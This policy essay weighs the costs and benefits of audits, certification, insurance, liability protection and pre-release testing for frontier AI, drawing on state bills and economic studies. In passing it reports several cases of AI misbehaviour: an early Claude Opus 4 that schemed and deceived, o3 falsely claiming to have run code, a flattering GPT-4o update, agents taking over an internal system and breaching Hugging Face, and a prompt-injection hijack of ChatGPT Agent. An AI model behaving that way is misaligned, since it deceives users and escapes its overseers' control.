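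The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the next version, under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. By January 2026, the Senate's floor analysis no longer listed any liability protection in the bill.

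Supporters of legal protection argue that developers will not volunteer for scrutiny without a reward. Senator Jerry McNerney's office originally presented the bill as a bargain in which companies that met voluntary standards became eligible for legal protections. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill both with and without those protections, but by January 2026 it was complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

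Opponents replied that companies would be buying immunity. The Judiciary Committee warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A company using the product might even avoid looking for them, in case what it learned proved it had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts already consider whether a company followed sound industry standards, so a careful developer could benefit from certification without a special defence.

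An invented example shows why both sides have a reasonable argument. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, so its developer would pay an average of $5 million in damages. An audit costs $1 million. A further precaution, which the auditor does not require, costs $2 million and would cut the chance of harm to 1%.

| Legal effect of the audit | Assumed share of damages it removes | Developer's saving from the audit | Audited developer's saving from the precaution |
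|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 100% | $5 million | $0 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 60% | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Relevant evidence | 10% | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |

With either of the stronger protections, the developer buys the audit but skips the precaution. If the audit counts only as relevant evidence, the developer takes the precaution instead of buying the audit. A strong protection could still be worthwhile if the audit forced the developer to take other valuable precautions, but the state would need to be confident in the auditors' standards, which California has yet to identify. Legislators can avoid the problem by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has done, because developers then need no reward for agreeing to one.

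Lawsuits can cost developers far more than state fines. S&P Global reports that Anthropic signed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors over pirated books in September 2025. The suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves are a better test of whether courts will penalise unsafe behaviour. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

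### Certification tied to insurance

AIUC, the insurer that also writes standards, wants to offer better insurance terms for safer AI agents. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. Companies would seek certification under its standard, AIUC-1, to save money on insurance, so the state would not have to limit victims' rights.

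Schellman describes a partnership in which it collects the audit evidence, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. AIUC runs the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter, so a failure at one company can become a test that another has to pass. Incident records therefore have a practical use even when the company that had the incident faces no penalty.

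AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests and profits when companies buy cover. But unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer pays claims when it misjudges a client, so AIUC has a reason to be strict about common and moderately expensive failures. The incentive is weaker for disasters because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. On a $10 million policy, it loses the same amount whether the client causes $10 million or $1 billion of harm.

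In October 2026, AIUC joined the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, in offering a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountants' report on a company's controls over security and data (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Many software companies already buy SOC 2 reports to satisfy their customers, so the partnership could spread AIUC-1 quickly among businesses that sell AI agents. It is less likely to affect how a frontier developer trains or tests a model before release.

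There is little evidence yet that certification reduces losses. AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* reports that in February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1. Insurers will need years of claims data to learn whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones.

Other insurers are preparing to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover starting in January 2026, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected most kinds of policy to include some exclusion soon, but did not yet know how broad the exclusions would be.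 Exclusions could lead companies to buy separate AI policies with safety conditions. Companies could also go without cover. No insurer would then check them, and small companies might be unable to compensate their victims.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessment of it. They want the federal FRONTIER Act to create licensed verifiers who could provide one. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and considered itself qualified to become a certifier, so he has an interest in this market. Independent assessments would help insurers compare companies' precautions, but not estimate how often catastrophes happen. With so little history to draw on, insurers would have to rely heavily on judgement to set premiums for that risk.

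### Customers and publicity

Customers can act quickly when they can see a fault for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because its other results looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained publicly. Customers could not have noticed a hidden ability to help someone make a weapon in the same way, so for such dangers they depend on evaluators to publish clear findings about named products.

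The best evidence that publishing bad findings changes conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties for safety violations, which in most regions meant at least $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below this cutoff had committed similar violations, but those just above it were much more likely to be the subject of a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to compare how other workplaces in the same industry and area behaved afterwards.

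Johnson found that a press release reduced violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres by about 73%, and that injuries fell too. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Because the comparison relies on cases close to the cutoff, differences between safe and dangerous workplaces are unlikely to explain the result. His evidence suggests that employers feared how their own workers would react.

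This result may not carry over to frontier AI. OSHA's press releases warned many employers who might otherwise have received little attention. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they already follow one another's failures closely, so they may learn little from one more announcement. OSHA also publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, whereas most public knowledge of frontier incidents comes from the developers themselves, who could respond to bad publicity by disclosing less. Fear of losing staff might still strongly influence frontier developers, because they compete for a small number of researchers.

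The study is more directly relevant to the many businesses that use AI in hiring, health care or customer service. A regulator that inspected some of them and named the offenders could influence the rest. The summaries that California, New York and Illinois will publish cannot have this effect, because they will not name companies.

### When findings changed a release, and when they did not

Outsiders seldom know what a developer would have released without an evaluator's finding. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version, and the company's own tests suggested that the problem was largely fixed. But Anthropic had also found faults in the early version, and may never have intended to release it, so Apollo's advice was at most one of several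 reasons for the change.

The cause is clearer in the case of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The US government's testing centre found two security flaws in the product after its launch in July 2025. Testers who combined the flaws with a hidden instruction to the agent could take control of its session about half the time, and then impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The centre had no power to compel the repair, but the finding was specific, OpenAI could reproduce the attack, and fixing the flaws was a small burden compared with leaving customers exposed.

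Findings have had less visible effect when acting on them would have meant delaying a model. Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 made false claims about running code, but OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without announcing a delay or a fix in response. METR began reviewing the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 about a month after the model went on sale. The review led to a correction in the report but not to the model's withdrawal, because METR agreed that the risk was very low.

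METR's Frontier Risk Report gave OpenAI and the other participating companies a more serious warning, about rogue deployments of their internal agents. Even so, when agents took over one of OpenAI's internal systems in early July, the company paused its hacking test for only two days, and the breach of Hugging Face followed within a week.

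## Effects on the speed and cost of innovation

OpenAI lost two days of testing when it paused in July 2026. A longer pause might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would have delayed research on an unreleased model. Critics of outside oversight fear similar delays across the industry. The risk of delay depends heavily on the type of oversight, because annual audits and incident reports do not block releases.

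### How oversight slows developers down

Delay is probably the largest potential cost. A frontier model earns the most while it is ahead of its rivals, so a month's delay in release can use up much of its most profitable period.

The direct costs of an evaluation include the evaluator's fee, computing, and engineers' time answering questions. These costs are hardest for small companies to bear, since examining a start-up's model may take nearly as long as examining Google's.

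Evaluators can also leak secrets. If a rival learns an expensive training method, the developer loses part of its return and has less reason to invest in the next one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about the pace of its research.

Unclear rules also make it hard for companies to plan. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that the industry could not reasonably have expected the export controls that shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured it was safe, and the White House had not previously treated export controls as a possible tool. Cato called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, likewise complains that officials are preventing releases using unspecified criteria. Clear compulsory rules might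 therefore burden developers less than vague voluntary ones.

| Measure | Does a release have to wait? | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No | Staff time and legal exposure |
| Annual audit | No | Fees, staff time, access to secrets |
| Pre-release test with a deadline | Until the deadline, at most | Delay, unless testing starts early |
| Licence | Until the regulator approves | Delay of unknown length |

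### Time and money spent so far

Outside tests of frontier models have usually taken weeks. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

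Reviews of a developer's reasoning have taken longer but have not delayed a product. METR's spring 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report lasted about seven weeks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale throughout.

Prices for outside evaluations are hard to find. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, which would cost $275,000 at an assumed $10,000 per person-week. Computing can cost at least as much as labor, since the inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in credits. A full audit of a company's practices would cost more than either narrow project. If it cost $1 million, it would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $5 million.

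Official estimates are of little use for predicting the cost of a frontier audit. The analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not estimate what an audit would cost. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. An assessor would need far longer to examine a frontier developer than the products those figures cover, such as hiring software.

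### From 90 days to 30

A draft of Executive Order 14409 that Politico published on 22 May 2026 gave officials 90 days to review a model before its release. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave them up to 30 days.

According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Trump put off signing the longer version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Its source is Craig McDonogh, founder of Ethicore Advisors. O'Brien adds that the 30-day limit was shorter than some in the industry had expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Neither account gives a technical reason for 90 days or 30, so the final limit looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long a competent test takes.

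The 30 days need not delay a release. They come before the planned release to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access, so a developer can hand over a nearly finished model and keep preparing the product. The order also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

The policy's reversals may have hurt companies more than the window did, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that disappears and returns. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to test powerful systems and share the results. His administration called those requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", then brought back a narrower, voluntary version 17 months later.

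### When a test is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows what a pre-release test has to achieve. The test pays for itself if the harm it could prevent is greater than:

(cost of delay per day × days of delay) ÷ (chance of a grave flaw × chance that the test finds it)

Suppose that a test delays a model's release by 10 days and that each day of delay costs $5 million, for a total of $50 million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and a 50% chance that the test finds the flaw if there is one. If the developer fixes whatever the test finds, the test has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the flaw would do more than $10 billion of harm ($50 million divided by 0.005).

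Evaluators can lower that figure by testing while the developer is still working on the model. If they finish most of the work early and final checks delay the release by only two days, the threshold falls to $2 billion. If testing causes no delay, only the direct cost remains. The table uses the same probabilities throughout.

| Arrangement | Days of delay | Cost | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
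| All testing after the model is finished | 10 | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Most testing during development | 2 | $10 million | $2 billion |
| All testing during development, for a $1 million fee | 0 | $1 million | $200 million |
| 30-day review while the release waits | 30 | $150 million | $30 billion |
| 90-day review while the release waits | 90 | $450 million | $90 billion |

California sets its property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 billion. At these odds, damage of that size would not justify a 10-day wait, but it would justify doing all the testing during development.

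A longer test should also find more flaws. If 90 days of testing raised the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 70%, the extra 60 days would cost $300 million and add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of preventing the harm. That would be worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $150 billion. The first few weeks of testing are therefore much easier to justify than the third month, unless some dangers take months to find, as the GPT-4 tester said they did.

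False alarms raise the threshold slightly. If the 10-day test wrongly flagged 2% of safe models and each mistake added 20 days of delay, the average extra cost would be about $2 million and the threshold would rise to about $10.4 billion. The chance of a grave flaw affects the threshold far more, which would be $1 billion at 10% and $100 billion at 0.1%. Nobody has measured this chance for frontier models, so people who disagree about the value of testing may be assuming different odds.

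The developer's calculation will differ from society's. If the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of any harm, it would not choose the 10-day test unless the harm exceeded $100 billion. The $5 million a day may overstate society's loss, because customers can use an older model or a rival's while they wait. It may instead understate the loss if the new model would have helped hospitals or repaired software flaws during those days.

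Testing during development has drawbacks. The model keeps changing, so an early result may not hold for the version that customers get, though a short final test of whatever has changed can deal with this. Evaluators also need closer access to the developer's work, which increases the risk of leaks. Developers have to accept that added risk in exchange for a faster release.

### Workplace inspections in California

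Evidence from older industries can show how different kinds of oversight affect businesses. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied random inspections by California's safety regulator in dangerous industries. It used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited.

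Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no evidence of damage to employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

Officials chose workplaces for inspection at random, but the researchers did not have the list the names were drawn from, so they had to choose matching workplaces themselves. Because the comparison was therefore not quite a randomised trial, the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence "moderate".

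The same researchers later ran a stronger test with federal data on 13,251 workplaces in a lottery for inspections between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, among workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effect on business outcomes.

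An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but he relied on the California result, and the later trial suggests a smaller benefit.

These studies are encouraging for random spot checks and audits of AI companies, because the inspectors did not make employers wait for permission to operate. But neither study measured innovation. An AI audit may also expose a developer's most valuable methods, whereas a factory can install a guard on a machine without revealing how it designs its products.

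### Approval of medical devices

Licensing looks more costly. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

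A rule that makes pioneers wait longest also gives companies a reason to let someone else go first. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval was meaningfully faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from officials and companies working out what evidence was needed. AI evaluators are still working this out today. Agreed standards would help developers as well as auditors, and California might save developers time by writing its standards before it makes any test compulsory.

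Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the opposite change, in which the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Innovation increased in the deregulated types, most of all among small firms and firms with little regulatory experience. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices, and suggests that companies may have taken more care because deregulation exposed them to more lawsuits.

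This is the best evidence here for critics of licensing. But the regulator had years of experience with those devices before it relaxed the rules, and nobody has that experience with a new frontier model. The result also depends partly on courts being able to make companies pay for harm, and a developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe if the damages exceeded the company's value.

### French firms with 49 employees

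*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) uses records of firms' size and patents to study how French companies behave as they approach 50 employees. At that size, they take on many extra labour duties, including setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff.

The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold. Firms there also responded less when demand for their products grew, apparently because an invention that made them expand would also bring the extra duties. The economists fitted a model to these data and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%, much as a 2.5% tax on profits would. Nearly all the loss was in small improvements. Radical inventions suffered little, perhaps because a firm with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees anyway.

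The French duties were permanent and expensive for a company of that size. A $1 million annual audit would be a much smaller burden for an AI developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, and few companies would give up growth to avoid it. The French result is a stronger warning against a low threshold, under which an audit could take a tenth of a start-up's income.

### How oversight can speed innovation up

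Mishandling an accident can set back an innovative company, as it did Cruise. California suspended the robotaxi company's permits after it incompletely reported a 2023 crash that injured a person, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Cruise had other problems, but honest reporting might have kept regulators' trust. Its rival Waymo expanded. It was able to keep operating partly because officials had grounds to distinguish it from Cruise.

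Without independent evidence of which developers contain their agents, officials may restrict all of them. Governor Newsom called for stronger rules after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and such rules would also affect developers that had no part in the break-ins. A company has a better case for lighter treatment if an independent audit shows that it already contains its agents.

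Shared reports can also help companies avoid repeating one another's mistakes, and insurers may offer better terms to those that pass an audit. No one yet knows how much faster customers adopt audited products. Government approval might not reassure many of them. The Federation of American Scientists cites a February 2026 Pew report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Customers might trust an auditor with a record of exposing failures more than an official certificate.

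### Who should carry the burden

Revenue thresholds protect small companies, but they also exempt those with dangerous models. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training measure the effort put into a model rather than what it can do. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls such thresholds arbitrary. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses risky ones. Illinois reduces the burden on harmless models by requiring audits only of developers that exceed both a computing and a revenue threshold, but this also means more risky models are missed. Small developers could instead take a cheap initial test and undergo a full audit only if the result were worrying.

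Lawmakers can also choose whether to regulate the model or its uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for uses can be as onerous as rules for models, or more so, in reply to the usual argument that rules for models burden developers but leave users freer. If, for example, 10,000 businesses use one model, a single $1 million audit would cost $100 per business, whereas separate assessments at $5,000 each would cost $50 million in total. The shared audit is the better way to check whether the model can help someone build a weapon. It would not reveal whether a particular employer uses the model to discriminate, so some businesses would still need their own assessment.

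### One audit for several governments

Companies complain most about having to satisfy many governments at once. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), its economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this risk "the 50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats kept stopping to pay tolls. TechNet, the technology trade group, told California legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own audit schemes, and that different states' "best practices" might be technically incompatible.

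Differences between state laws are still a small problem for frontier developers. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, though only Illinois requires an audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism". Levi and colleagues note that developers have time to work out how to combine their compliance programmes for the three states. Internationally, however, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that governments still disagree on key definitions and on which developers the rules should cover.

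Mutual recognition would prevent most of the duplication. Amendments to SB 813 in July 2026 would have required California's planned commission to accept an audit prepared for substantially similar rules elsewhere, if the audit also met California's own rules. If five states each demanded a $1 million audit, a developer would pay $5 million. With one shared audit and $100,000 of extra work for each of the other four states, it would pay $1.4 million.

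If governments recognise each other's audits, one lenient auditor could satisfy every state, so governments need to inspect the auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill would also override new state laws on audits and incident reporting. He considers it the most promising federal proposal so far because it licenses verifiers to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate and leaves technical detail out of the law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) also wants one federal law to replace the states' rules, and calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Americans for Responsible Innovation's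 *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let federal law override state laws only where Congress had put a strong scheme in place.

The last position is the most convincing on present evidence. Ending duplicate incident reports would save developers little, while a weak federal law that cancelled Illinois's audits would remove the only compulsory ones in the country. The case for a single national scheme will strengthen if states begin to require audits that conflict with each other.

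### Secrecy, deadlines and voluntary entry

Executive Order 14409 promises participating developers confidentiality, cybersecurity, and protection against theft by insiders and misuse of their intellectual property. These terms make it safer to hand over a model early, which helps avoid delay. But if officials never share what they find, other developers cannot learn from it. Officials could publish a general description of a flaw after the developer has fixed it, and keep the model's design secret.

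A deadline on testing limits how long it can delay a model's release. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed a federal test in June 2026 that models would undergo before release. The test could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead after a set date. This would remove the open-ended wait that makes licensing so costly. But a model with a serious flaw could reach the market if the testers ran out of time, and the public would depend on the developer to act on an unfavourable result.

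Testers are more likely to miss deadlines if they lack money. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, puts the US testing centre's budget at $15 million. If delay costs $5 million a day, holding up one model for a month because the centre was busy would cost $150 million, ten times that budget. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year. Companies that dislike delay have good reason to support that spending.

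Voluntary review spares companies that find the process too expensive, but it also lets those that most need review stay out. McDonogh told PPC Land that careful companies would join the federal review and win the government's approval, while less careful ones would decline and suffer no consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. If he is right, participation depends on the threat of those rules, which could fade with the next change of policy.

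### Is some slowing desirable?

Opponents of stricter rules propose different alternatives. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage the industry to regulate itself. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argues that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians.

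John Bailey accepts more regulation than either. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, he calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing technical tests into law, but a weaker one against Illinois's audits. Those audits check whether a developer has followed the law and its own published plan, which it can revise as the technology changes.

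Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress called the Illinois requirement premature because AI had no certified auditors or settled methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* considers this argument weak. Illinois gave the industry about 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. Setting a date when demand will begin may do more to create an auditing profession than waiting for one to appear, although the first audits will probably be uneven.

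Third Way wants the government to keep any model that fails a safety review off the market. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March 2024 it said it was not obvious what standards tests should apply, and that governments and companies should learn by building trial versions. By June 2026 its chief executive was comparing frontier models to aeroplanes and calling for binding tests. Anthropic's support does not show that the cost would be low for everyone, because rules that only the largest companies can afford might protect it from new competitors.

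Some economists see value in delay. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may do damage that people discover only over time. In the model, gradual adoption is better because society learns more about the danger before it depends on the technology. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly at first. The model concerns how quickly businesses adopt a technology, so it supports caution over using AI in hospitals or power grids more directly than it supports a pause in research.

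A developer that waits 30 days on its own may lose customers to rivals, which is a problem with Howell's preference for leaving the matter to companies. It would lose far fewer under a rule that made its rivals wait too, but a national rule solves the problem only among the companies it covers. McDonogh points out that Chinese developers will not submit their models for American review under any circumstances, so a long compulsory wait in the United States could reduce American developers' lead without making Chinese models any safer. This is a reason to keep waits short and test during development. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports and annual audits, which don't delay releases.

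Winter and Bullock suggest starting with measures that give governments information and skills without creating significant barriers, such as reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could collect evidence about the burden in the same way, by recording what each audit cost and how many days each test delayed a release. Lawmakers could then use those figures to set the next testing window instead of bargaining over it.
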